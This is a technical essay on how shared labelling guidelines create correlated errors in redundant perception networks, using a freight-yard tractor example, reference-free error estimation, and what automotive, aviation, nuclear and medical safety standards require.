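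In *Illumination-aware Faster R-CNN for Robust Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) used both the old and the corrected labels to score detectors that combine the two images. Measured miss rates were generally 10 to 15 percentage points lower with the corrected labels. The old labels also failed to distinguish between good detectors. Once a detector's miss rate on the corrected labels fell below about 25 percent, its rate on the old ones varied between 30 and 35 percent, because better detectors found more of the unlabelled people and these detections were counted as errors.

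The detectors did not share these labelling errors, so correcting the labels raised their scores. In the freight yard, a new guideline should lower both networks' scores, because they have learned not to detect the people it adds to the labels.

Relabelling may not be enough to repair the networks. Li and colleagues only wanted to detect standing people, so they removed one of their detector's standard box shapes to make it faster. If the freight company's developers had done the same, the new labels would reveal that the networks miss people on the ground, but retraining on those labels might not fully solve the problem.

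### A different instrument

Annotators who study the same recordings as the networks can't mark a person who doesn't appear in them. Data from another instrument can supply the missing evidence, and sometimes also show that expert annotators were using a poor rule.

For macular oedema, ground truth can come from an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina directly. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi et al., 2018) compared three specialists' readings of 1,033 ordinary eye photographs with OCT results for the same eyes. The specialists recognised 82 to 85 percent of the eyes with swelling at the centre of the retina, but they correctly cleared only 45 to 50 percent of the eyes without it. They might have scored much better against another panel of photograph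 readers, because all the readers would have relied on the same fatty deposits as signs of swelling. The paper cites a study in which a third of eyes with swelling on the scan lacked such signs in the photograph.

They also trained a network on photographs labelled with the scan results. It identified 85 percent of the swollen eyes and correctly classified 80 percent of the others as not swollen. The network's only input was the photographs, so the photographs must have contained useful information that the specialists' rule ignored. A network trained on the specialists' own grades would have been unlikely to learn to use that information.

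Even with a scan, someone has to set a convention for how thick a retina must be to count as swollen. Varadarajan and colleagues chose 250 micrometres at the centre point. For a second dataset, from the United States, the definition was based on the average thickness of a central area, and the network's sensitivity was only 57 percent. The patients and selection rules also differed, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the change of definition.

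In driving, the closest equivalent is a satellite receiver on each test target. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception*, receivers with a correction signal can measure position to within a few centimetres, but buildings, trees and tunnels disturb them. A pedestrian can carry the equipment in a backpack, but this changes how the pedestrian looks to the sensors under test. Most other road users carry no receiver, so this method provides no reference data for them.

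Separate ground truth is easier to produce in a freight yard, because the company controls the gate and can give every visiting driver a small tag. The tag gives the wearer's position, standing or sitting, so no annotator has to decide whether to count that person. But the signal will be worst under a trailer, where the mechanic lies, so the company might add radio beacons at surveyed positions around the yard.

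Cameras on masts, drones or helicopters also cover people without tags and can see behind parked vehicles. *Providentia* (2019) used a helicopter to check a system of roadside sensors on a motorway. Each pixel covered 6 centimetres of road, and two minutes of recording gave 2,139 usable vehicle observations. The helicopter reference data contained few false detections but missed a few dark vehicles. Roadside cameras may also miss dark vehicles, so two cameras at very different heights can still make the same error.

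Combining instruments introduces new errors. If the clocks of a drone and a car differ by a tenth of a second, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second will appear a metre out of place. *Accuracy Characterization of the Vehicle State Estimation from Aerial Imagery* (2020) found that the simplifying assumptions behind drone measurements can together cause statistically significant errors. Rare faults in an automatic reference may not matter in a small experiment, but *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception* warns that a safety test is large enough for them to occur.

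Aerial footage also needs labels, so if the freight company films the yard from a mast, its annotators will need the new guideline for that video too.

### Later outcomes

Later evidence can sometimes answer a question that nobody could answer at the time. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and years of follow-up can show whether treatment worked. Such evidence can expose errors shared by the model, the annotators and the instrument.

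Clinical outcomes such as biopsy results and cancer recurrences are less objective than they seem, because someone has to notice and record them. Doctors usually take a biopsy only if something looks suspicious, so biopsies rarely correct a case that everyone wrongly considered healthy. *RadOnc-GPT* (Holmes, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of a cancer registry in which automated flags may have missed up to half of the true recurrences. In the paper's own study of bone damage after radiotherapy, most errors in doctors' reference labels came from outdated or incorrect clinical records.

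In the yard, the outcomes would be injuries, near misses and complaints from drivers. A single report of a tractor failing to stop for a seated driver would show that the guideline was wrong. But a driver who is never in the tractor's way has nothing to report, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the networks detect people on the ground. The company also can't wait for injuries before deciding whether to release the tractor. Outcomes are more useful after release, as a reason to correct the guideline and relabel old recordings.

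### Staged and simulated scenes

Testers can stage a scene, such as one where a person sits down beside a trailer before the tractor arrives. They then know that the person is there without labelling the recording. Each scene takes a lot of work to stage, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception* notes that proving grounds may lack realism, for example when they reproduce rain.

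Simulation makes such scenes much cheaper to produce. A simulator generates the sensor data from a list of objects, and that list also serves as the reference. It can also supply matching views that would be hard to record in reality. For example, *CARLA-Air* (2026) describes a simulator that places drones and cars in the same virtual town. In one test, the simulator produced 500 pairs of aerial and street-level images with no time difference between the views.

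The choice of scenes can still reintroduce the old convention. A test engineer who thinks of pedestrians as people who walk will stage walking people, and a simulator may offer only upright figures. A simulator also lists people who are completely hidden behind a wall, so someone must decide how much of a person has to be visible before a miss counts as a failure. A network that detects every simulated mechanic may still miss a real one in dirty overalls under a dark chassis.

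The freight company would do best to combine methods that fail for different reasons. Relabelling the existing recordings under a new guideline would be the cheapest way to find visible people on the ground. Tags would then show how many others were not visible in the recordings, and staged scenes would supply enough cases to measure how often the networks miss people on the ground.

### Why reviewing only the disagreements is not enough

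When two references cover the same scenes, reviewers can save work by checking only the scenes where the references differ. Holmes and colleagues did this with an AI agent that read patients' records and labelled their outcomes. The agent disagreed with the doctors' labels for 48 of 395 patients. Specialists reviewed those cases and found the doctors' labels wrong in 30 and the agent wrong in 13. They could not settle the other 5. After the review, the agent's measured accuracy for bone damage rose from 84.5 to 95.2 percent.

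The review found real errors, but it could only raise the agent's score. Nobody checked the other 347 patients, for whom the agent and the doctors agreed. Both relied on the same hospital's records, so if the damage was not recorded, both were likely to miss it.

In its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against using it to calculate performance. In the guidance's worked example, a new test and an imperfect older test agree on 211 of 220 patients. Both are wrong about 7 of those 211, including 6 sick patients whom both report as negative. An investigator rechecks only the 9 disagreements with an accurate reference, finds the new test right in 8, and corrects the older test's result in those cases.

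| | Before the recheck | After rechecking disagreements only | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test's results counted as correct | 211 of 220 (95.9%) | 219 of 220 (99.5%) | 212 of 220 (96.4%) |
| Share of sick patients detected | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 45 of 46 (97.8%) | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |

The recheck makes the estimates worse, even though every correction is right. It can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so even a coin flip would appear to improve the result, as the FDA points out. To get an unbiased estimate, an investigator must also check at least some of the agreed cases against an accurate reference. In the example, rechecking a random 50 of the 211 patients with agreeing results would have had an 85 percent chance of exposing at least one shared error.

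Disagreements are still worth investigating if the original score stays unchanged. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, the researchers investigated disputed samples with further laboratory tests and published the findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

### Auditing the agreed cases

Suppose the freight company's old and new labels differ on 600 of the 30,000 scenes, and experts review all 600. The company then draws 3,000 scenes at random from the 29,400 where the labels agree and checks them against the best evidence it has, such as tag positions and footage from the mast. If it finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.1 percent of the agreed labels are wrong (3 divided by 3,000, by the formula used earlier for failure-free tests).

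That bound still allows about 29 wrong labels among the agreed scenes. The company wanted to show that the networks fail together in fewer than one in 10,000 scenes, or three in the whole dataset. An audit of this size can therefore reveal that the references share a frequent kind of error, but it can't rule out a rare one that matters. The company can check more scenes in places where people tend to sit, such as beside parked trailers, as long as it also samples the other scenes and weights the results accordingly.

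If the experts find six errors, the estimated error rate is 0.2 percent, or about 59 scenes. Correcting only those six would leave about 53 uncorrected. The company should instead find out what the six have in common and relabel every scene of that kind.

The bound is of little use if the auditors follow the old guideline, because they would confirm its mistakes. The satellite project's first correction went wrong in a similar way, because a new check relied on a misread status code.

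Some scenes will stay undecided, such as a dark shape under a tarpaulin. Leaving them out would remove many of the hardest cases from the test. When a diagnostic test itself gives an unclear result, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, counting such results first as positive and then as negative. Baltay and colleagues did the same with their 23 doubtful X-rays, and the benefit of the network's advice was not significant either way. For the yard, the cautious choice is to count the doubtful shape as a person when calculating how often the networks miss someone, and to report alongside it the rate when the shape is not counted as a person.

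### Common formats or deliberate differences?

Two references are much easier to compare if they use the same file format, class names and box rules. ASAM, an industry body that publishes data standards for vehicle development, created the OpenLABEL standard for this purpose. ASAM found that organisations categorised and described road users in very different ways, and it blames the lack of a common standard for several of the industry's problems. In its release statement, ASAM said that experts from 22 member companies had worked on OpenLABEL and that it expected a noticeable increase in the quality of labelled data.

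Without a common annotation standard, separately produced labels are hard to reconcile. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) describes datasets that differ both in where annotators draw boxes and in what the class names mean, so researchers need a trained model to convert one dataset's labels into another's. A company with two incompatible references would spend much of its review on questions such as whether a person's rucksack belongs inside the box.

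Separate labels can even discourage researchers from using a dataset. CVC-14 contains pairs of infrared and visible images of pedestrians. Its creators labelled the two images in each pair separately because they don't line up well. *Box-level Segmentation Supervised Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some annotations exist in only one image of a pair. An unmatched label might mean that one sensor could not see the person, or that an annotator made a mistake. The researchers used the aligned KAIST images instead, as did Li and colleagues. That made the detectors easier to compare, but KAIST's original labels had omitted the same people for both sensors.

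A common standard can spread one bad definition to every company that adopts it. If a shared list defined a pedestrian as a person standing or walking, even an independent test laboratory using it would pass networks that ignore a seated driver.

Much of this conflict goes away if companies share the format and keep their definitions separate. ASAM's concept paper describes the OpenLABEL format as flexible enough for many kinds of labelling, from simple boxes to relations between objects, so one file format could hold labels made under two different guidelines. But OpenLABEL also covers labelling methods and builds on ontologies, which are formal lists of concepts and how they relate. A company that adopts these methods or ontologies should check them against its own hazard analysis.

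The freight company could tell both teams to mark every person they can see and to record posture as a separate attribute. Analysts can then leave out seated people for a project on walking and include them for a collision test without relabelling the images. The teams would still write their own rules for harder questions, such as whether to mark a person when only their legs are visible under a trailer. If one team marks the legs and the other does not, someone at the company has to decide whether the tractor should stop in that case.

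## Can redundant channels be assessed without any reference?

Labels, tags and staged scenes cost money, and a fleet of vehicles records far more data than anyone could label. Engineers have therefore tried to estimate error rates from the channels' outputs alone. Accurate channels should mostly agree, so a channel that often disagrees with the others is probably often wrong. Statisticians can calculate exact error rates from how often the channels disagree, provided that the channels err independently.

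### How agreement can reveal error rates

Suppose the camera network is wrong on a share e₁ of scenes and the lidar network on a share e₂, whether or not a person is present. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the disagreement rate d₁₂ satisfies

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

One equation can't determine two unknowns. If the company adds a radar channel, it can measure three disagreement rates and solve for three error rates:

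(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃).

If the camera and the lidar disagree on 3.92 percent of a set of unlabelled scenes, and each disagrees with the radar on 6.8 percent, the error rates are 2 percent for the camera, 2 percent for the lidar and 5 percent for the radar.

Real channels miss people at one rate and raise false alarms at another, which adds unknowns. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows when the data are still enough to estimate them. The approach is called a latent-class model because each case belongs to a hidden ("latent") class, such as sick or healthy.

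Two channels produce four possible patterns: both report a person, only the camera does, only the lidar does, or neither does. The shares of scenes showing each pattern add up to one, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: the share of scenes with a person, and a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each channel. A second yard supplies three more independent numbers but adds only one unknown, its own share of scenes with a person. Three channels in a single yard produce eight patterns, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* counts seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

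In general, R channels in S populations supply (2^R − 1)S numbers for 2R + S unknowns.

| Channels | Populations | Independent frequencies | Unknowns | Left over for checking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Too few to solve |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

The second population helps only if the proportion of people there differs from that in the first, since otherwise it repeats the same frequencies. Each channel must also have the same error rates in both populations. A busy yard and a quiet one would meet the first condition but perhaps not the second, because people in a busy yard are more often partly hidden.

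Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of infected people, close to the 3.0 and 3.3 percent missed among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis. This agreement is somewhat surprising, because Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests have related bases. The 362 patients all had tuberculosis, so their results could not confirm the estimated false-positive rates.

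### The mirror solution

The formula for three channels gives the square of 1 − 2e₁, so an error rate of 98 percent fits the disagreements as well as 2 percent does. Hui and Walter's model has the same ambiguity. The outputs would be the same if every channel were usually wrong and the true states were reversed. An analyst has to rule this out by assumption, usually that a channel's two error rates total less than 100 percent.

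*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this condition to language models that judge the same answer several times, using a statistical model that allows the repeated judgements to be correlated. In one test, the smallest language model in the study accepted 78.6 percent of wrong answers, so a majority vote of its judgements would usually accept a wrong answer. It still met the condition, because its two error rates added up to only 90.8 percent.

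The freight-yard networks easily meet the condition when all scenes are taken together. But on scenes with a person on the ground, both networks are wrong far more often than right, and an analyst who looked only at the outputs could not identify those scenes.

### Trials on vehicle sensors

Berk and colleagues, whose calculations for redundant sensors depended on an assumed correlation, also asked whether sensors can be tested without a reference, and outlined a method in 2018. The analyst picks an area that several sensors cover and records, at each moment, which of them report an object there. The analyst then uses Bayesian estimation to estimate each sensor's detection and false-alarm probabilities and parameters for the dependence between sensors.

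Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, tested reference-free assessment on synthetic data. It recovered the correct reliabilities when the statistical model adequately described the sensors' errors and their dependence. Assessing sensors this way would let ordinary cars with human drivers and standard sensors supply test data on a large scale. But the main challenge they identify is checking, without a reference, that the model is appropriate. In a synthetic dataset, researchers know the dependence because they created it.

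*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) reported the first of two later trials on real data. It compared the estimates for five sensors with a reference based on high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates did not match the reference exactly but were of the same order of magnitude. That may be enough to find a poor sensor, but a severalfold error matters when a claim depends on a particular failure rate. The comparison also could not reveal errors that the sensors shared with the reference.

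Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, used public driving data from Waymo, an automated-taxi company. They converted each sensor's list of objects into a yes/no record of whether an area was occupied. Some of their estimates were close to the sensors' actual reliabilities, but the results were not robust across parameter sets, so a team with no reference would not know which set's estimates to believe.

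### A shared error looks like correct agreement

The assumption of independence is in doubt for channels that learned from the same labels. Earlier, the camera and lidar networks each failed on 2 percent of scenes, and they failed together on 1.5 percent because both ignored people on the ground. The table applies the three-channel formula to this pair with different third sources. Each cell lists the rates for the camera, the lidar and the third source, in that order.

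| Third source | True error rates | Estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Radar network, with all three channels independent | 2%, 2%, 5% | 2%, 2%, 5% |
| Radar network that also ignores people on the ground | 2%, 2%, 5% | 0.5%, 0.5%, 3.5% |
| New labels that include people on the ground | 2%, 2%, 0.5% | 0.5%, 0.5%, 2% |

When all three networks share the error, every estimate is too low by the shared 1.5 points. This calculation used no labels, but its camera and lidar estimates equal the error rates recorded earlier with the faulty labels, because the networks' outputs follow the same guideline as those labels.

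More channels would not help if they all learned the same guideline. The model's hidden class would then be "someone who counts under the guideline is present" rather than "a person is present". The channels' remaining errors would be independent given that class, so the model would fit the data well however many channels there were.

The result in the last row is worse. The new labels are correct for the people on the ground, but the two networks make the same errors on them, and the formula counts that agreement as evidence of accuracy. It therefore swaps the error rates, assigning 0.5 percent to the networks and 2 percent to the labels, and both figures look plausible.

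An impossible solution to the equations can serve as a warning. Hui and Walter note that the solution can contain complex numbers or probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case they search for the best values within that range. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) instead uses trios of classifiers to show how an analyst can detect highly correlated errors. The absence of a warning proves little, however, because all the estimates in the table are possible values.

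### Can the data show which channels are dependent?

With four or more channels, some frequencies are left over after estimating the independent model's parameters, so an analyst can use them to check whether the model fits. If it does not, the analyst usually finds the pair of channels it fits worst and adds a dependence between them.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones tested this practice by simulation in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024). They simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and used 504 combinations of test accuracy, number of patients and other settings. For each combination, they generated 1,000 datasets and fitted a model that assumed independence.

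Three common checks found some lack of fit in 65 to 74 percent of the datasets. They identified the dependent pair of tests in only 10 to 12 percent, and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 50 to 65 percent. In a typical case where every test was 90 percent accurate, dependence between the first two tests raised their agreement from 82 to 87 percent. The model accounted for this by overestimating how many patients those tests detected. It then predicted 79 percent agreement between the other two tests, when the actual figure was 82 percent, so the checks flagged the wrong pair.

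The model overestimated the sensitivity of the dependent tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true sensitivity only about 18 percent of the time. With 5,000 patients, this fell to about 5 percent because more data narrowed the intervals around a wrong value.

The checks worked well in some settings where the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones. In one, where the independent tests were 90 percent accurate and the dependent ones 60 percent, the checks identified the right pair every time. But a company with two independent channels that were much more accurate than the others would already have something close to a reference.

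An analyst could instead include a dependence between every pair of channels from the start. For four channels, this adds 12 unknowns to the original nine, because each of the six pairs needs one dependence for when a person is present and another for when nobody is. The 15 frequencies are too few to determine all 21 unknowns. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for panels of language models, because the models share training data and often learn from one another's outputs. Without that assumption, the frequencies determine only a range of possible error rates.

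### What follows from disagreement alone

Some conclusions need no assumption about dependence. If the camera and lidar networks disagree on 100 of 10,000 scenes, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so the worse network has made at least 50 errors and its error rate is at least 0.5 percent. A safety claim needs an upper limit on the error rate, which this comparison can't provide because the networks could both be wrong on any scene where they agree.

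Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, develops this kind of reasoning for graders who take a test without an answer key. The method lists every combination of scores that is consistent with the observed answers. A result specifies how many questions have "a" and how many have "b" as the correct answer, and how many of each the grader got right. On a ten-question test, one grader has 286 possible results before anyone sees the answers. If the grader answers "a" four times and "b" six times, 35 remain, including a perfect score and a score of zero.

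Comparing two graders can rule out more. Corrada-Emmanuel used 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, in which a grader picks the better answer or declares a tie. The dataset's creators declared ten ties, and the language model GPT-4 declared three. Whatever the right answers were, the two graders could not both have been more than 46 percent correct on every category, so an alarm set to require more than that would have gone off. Measured against human experts' votes, the lowest score was about 14 percent, for GPT-4 on ties, which is well below the 46 percent limit.

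The alarm can't identify which grader is at fault, and Corrada-Emmanuel states plainly that logic can never detect errors on which the graders agree.

### Uses that survive the objection

Disagreement between channels is easy to record in vehicles already on the road. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied lane-keeping systems in 13 production car models over 39,800 seconds of mostly difficult driving. It compared the dashboard display, which shows whether the car detects the lane markings, with the confidence of a separate camera system and with the driver's steering. A latent-class model estimated that the display flagged only 47 percent of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive, while the separate system had low confidence during 80 percent of them.

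Those percentages depend on the errors being independent, which is doubtful here. Lane-keeping systems and the separate system both rely on cameras, and strong steering and low camera confidence were both more common where the road curved. With three signals and one population, estimating the model used all the available frequencies, so none were left to check it. Yang and colleagues point out that the display reported a loss in 45 percent of the separate system's low-confidence seconds, almost the same as the model's figure. The result is therefore close to a direct comparison of two systems.

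The comparison could still help an engineer decide which recordings and which manufacturer's display to investigate. In half of the periods when the separate system had low confidence for at least two seconds, the display never reported a loss. The share was 54 percent for Hyundai, 50 percent for Toyota and 10 percent for Honda. When the display gave no warning and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 percent more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane. However, if both systems confidently followed a repair seam instead of a lane marking, the comparison would not reveal the error.

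A latent-class model can also rank scenes for review by estimating the chance that each contains a person. This works for scenes where the channels disagree, but it puts shared errors at the bottom of the list. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 freight-yard scenes contain a person, and all three networks miss the 150 who are on the ground. If no network detects anyone in a scene, the model would put the chance of a person at about one in 12 million. The true figure is about one in 60, so this ranking can't replace the random audit of agreed scenes.

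The same calculation can include human labels as one more fallible channel, instead of treating them as the truth. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who build an answer key from experts' labels should report how accurate those experts could be, given their disagreements. Two annotators who disagree on 20 percent of yes/no labels can't both be more than 90 percent accurate.

For the freight yard, the table shows why the company should look at the scenes before accepting the resulting error rates. With the new labels as the third source, both networks contradict the labels on about 200 of the 10,000 scenes. The estimated rates suggest that the labels are mostly wrong in these scenes, but they are right in about 150 of them, where an engineer who opened the recordings would see drivers sitting on the ground.

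The estimates are more believable if one source has an unrelated basis, as Hui and Walter recommended. The company could compare the camera network with the tags that drivers wear, using two yards where people are present at different rates. The tags also register seated drivers, so the camera network's estimated miss rate would reflect that it misses them. However, the camera and the tag would still tend to fail together when someone is under a trailer.

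## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Tags, staged scenes and a second labelling guideline all cost money, so a company may do only what the rules for its industry demand. Three questions show how far those rules reach:

1. Must a team keep its test data separate from its training data?
2. Must someone independent produce or check the reference?
3. Must a company accept redundant channels on different data, or against different references?

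Laws and regulators' guidance are usually free to read, but ISO, IEC and UL sell their standards, and free previews often stop before the relevant clauses. Some answers about these standards therefore rest on a preview or on a summary by engineers who have used the standard.

### Dependent failure analysis for road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the main functional safety standard for road vehicles. Its Part 9, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers the analysis of dependent failures in clause 7 and has a framework for identifying them in Annex C. The free preview shows only the headings of both. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a page in a software manual, restates the standard's definition that failures are dependent if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities.

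The freight-yard networks meet this definition, so the definition covers a shared reference error. But their recorded failures look independent, so an analyst has to find the error by examining how the company built and tested the networks.

ISO 26262 gives companies a practical reason to claim that redundant elements are independent. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Under clause 5 of Part 9, a company can divide a demanding requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower level, provided they are sufficiently independent. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, an explanation of the 2011 edition by the safety consultancy exida, describes dependent failure analysis as the check on whether a single event or cause could defeat elements that should be independent.

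Young and Walker (2018) count seven groups of "initiators", or possible causes of dependent failure, in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, but find no easy way to quantify when an analysis of them is good enough. IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts for vehicles, scores the answers to a series of questions and uses the score to set β in failure-rate calculations. Young and Walker also want a numerical grade, but one that does not feed into failure rates, because many of the decisions concern systematic problems (a wrong labelling guideline would be one) rather than random ones.

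Analysts often work from checklists. One is *DFA failure initiators* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software. It lists shared libraries, configuration data, memory and many other possible causes. For diverse software, it adds the same personnel, the same development approach, and the same social and cultural context among different personnel. The last entry resembles the problem of annotators who share an unspoken idea of what a pedestrian is. The list has no entry for shared test data or labels, though it includes an instruction for users to add any initiators they need.

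Early attempts to apply ISO 26262 to machine learning concentrated on training. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) interprets "diverse software design", one of the standard's error-detection mechanisms, as using different kinds of model and different training sets. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adds different development teams. Neither list includes test data, and different training sets can still be labelled under the same labelling guideline.

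The 2020 paper also suggests that if three or more redundant learned components work independently, their wrong outputs might count as a "safe fault", for which ISO 26262 requires no safety measures. Applying this argument to three networks trained under the freight company's guideline would be dangerous, because one mistake in the guideline could make all three miss the same person.

*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) shows how a safety concept can omit a known labeling risk. In its example of a network that detects road lanes, the safety analysis lists incorrect lane annotations as a possible cause of worse performance, but the safety concept does not cover annotation quality.

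Part 9 excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from its scope. A network that has learned to ignore seated people is working as trained, and ISO 21448 covers that kind of insufficiency. A company could therefore argue that clause 7 does not apply to shared label errors. This argument is weak if the company also uses clause 5 to claim credit for redundancy, because a label error defeats that redundancy as thoroughly as a broken power supply.

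### Datasets in ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is less settled than a full international standard. According to the introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft, AI applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document sets out principles for building a safety argument for each project. Clause 11 covers data, including dataset safety analysis (11.4.3) and dataset verification (11.4.7), but ISO's preview of the published edition shows only the headings of these sections.

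*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), written from the viewpoint of engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, lists nine dataset properties required by ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means that information does not leak between datasets through their sources or collection methods. A team violates it by splitting consecutive video frames between the training and test sets, or by recording all the data on the same streets in the same weather.

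This is much stronger than having no items in common, but it concerns the relation between a training set and a test set, not between the references for two channels. The freight company's acceptance data from a different yard would count as independent under this description, even though the annotators used the old guideline.

Another requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 might expose the mistake. Hawkins (2025) reports in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, that safety analyses must look for dataset insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement. An analyst who compared the labelling guideline with the requirement to detect every person in the yard would find that the guideline left some people out, but one who examined only the recordings might conclude that the dataset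 was complete.

Hawkins gives an example in which a camera network detects stop signs. People who took no part in development create the verification dataset, and Hawkins calls this independence important. The company checks the labels differently, by training its annotators, giving them a rule that each box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part, and inspecting a random sample of boxes. Hawkins notes that labelling errors become more likely as the team grows and its practices vary.

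These measures make labels more consistent, but they don't check whether the rule itself is right. This is less of a problem for stop signs, because British traffic regulations define them. No regulation defines which people on the ground an annotator should mark, so the company has to write that definition itself, and someone else should check it.

The vehicle in the example has several parallel channels, but Hawkins verifies only the camera's sign detector. Annex G.1.2 of ISO/PAS 8800 discusses measures for architectural redundancy, but the annex is informative, so any advice it gives about shared references is not a requirement.

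UL 4600 is a standard for the safety of autonomous products. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, including testing and data integrity. Its scope, partly reproduced by GlobalSpec, covers the effects of inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased data, including training data, test data and other validation data. A safety case that simply assumed its test labels were correct would therefore be hard to defend under UL 4600. The scope does not specify whether two channels may share those labels.

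### Aviation rules still in preparation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives for applicants until formal rules exist, rather than definitive guidance. In the introduction, EASA identifies data management as one of the main challenges and names the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the training and verification datasets. Section C.3.1 contains the detailed objectives. Two channels could share the same data and each meet those three aims, provided the labels were correct.

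EASA is developing formal rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025, it issued a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The consultation was to last three months, and Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's September 2026 overview of its recent work did not list a second proposal.

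EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Redundant channels matter more in such operations because there may be nobody there to notice that both channels are wrong.

In its September overview for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions a regulator could ask an applicant. They include how the applicant selected, labelled and protected the datasets, and which evidence may need independent assessment. An authority could use these questions to ask about a shared guideline, but they do not specify which answers are acceptable.

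EASA is more definite about AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it can be relied on, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA does not discuss labelling tools here, but by the same logic, a company that uses a model to propose labels for an acceptance dataset would need to show that the model is reliable or have someone check its labels independently. A reviewer who works from the same guideline that shaped the model's suggestions would provide only a weak check.

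Industry is preparing a companion standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. In early December 2026, the European working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with publication targeted for 31 December. Supporting information and use cases were due in June 2027, so applicants may receive the standard first.

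### Diversity of people in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long analysed redundant systems as pairs. NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out a method for judging whether reactor protection systems are diverse enough to survive a common-cause failure. One of the six kinds of diversity it considers is human diversity, which two systems gain if they come from different companies, management teams, or designers and programmers. Having different people test, install or certify the systems also adds human diversity, but the report ranks this as the least effective of these measures.

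This document comes closest to the third question, because it compares two redundant systems and includes their testers. But it addresses who does the testing and not what they test against. If two different laboratories scored the freight-yard networks with labels made under the same guideline, both networks would still pass.

Other standards also treat independence mainly as a relation between people. For example, Part 2 of ISO 26262 grades how independent the reviewers of safety work must be, from a different person up to someone independent of the responsible department's management and release authority. Such rules reduce pressure to approve a product and make it more likely that someone will notice a colleague's mistake. They don't help much if the independent reviewer accepts the company's definition of what counts as a person in the test data.

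### Medical devices

Medical guidance goes furthest on the second question. The FDA recommends a firewall between developers and test data, and it asks for a description of the reference and the annotators' instructions. Neither is legally required, and describing a reference does not prove it correct.

The FDA's recommendation to run a new device and an older one on the same cases is also relevant to the third question, but the comparison is meant to show that the devices behave alike, not that their errors differ.

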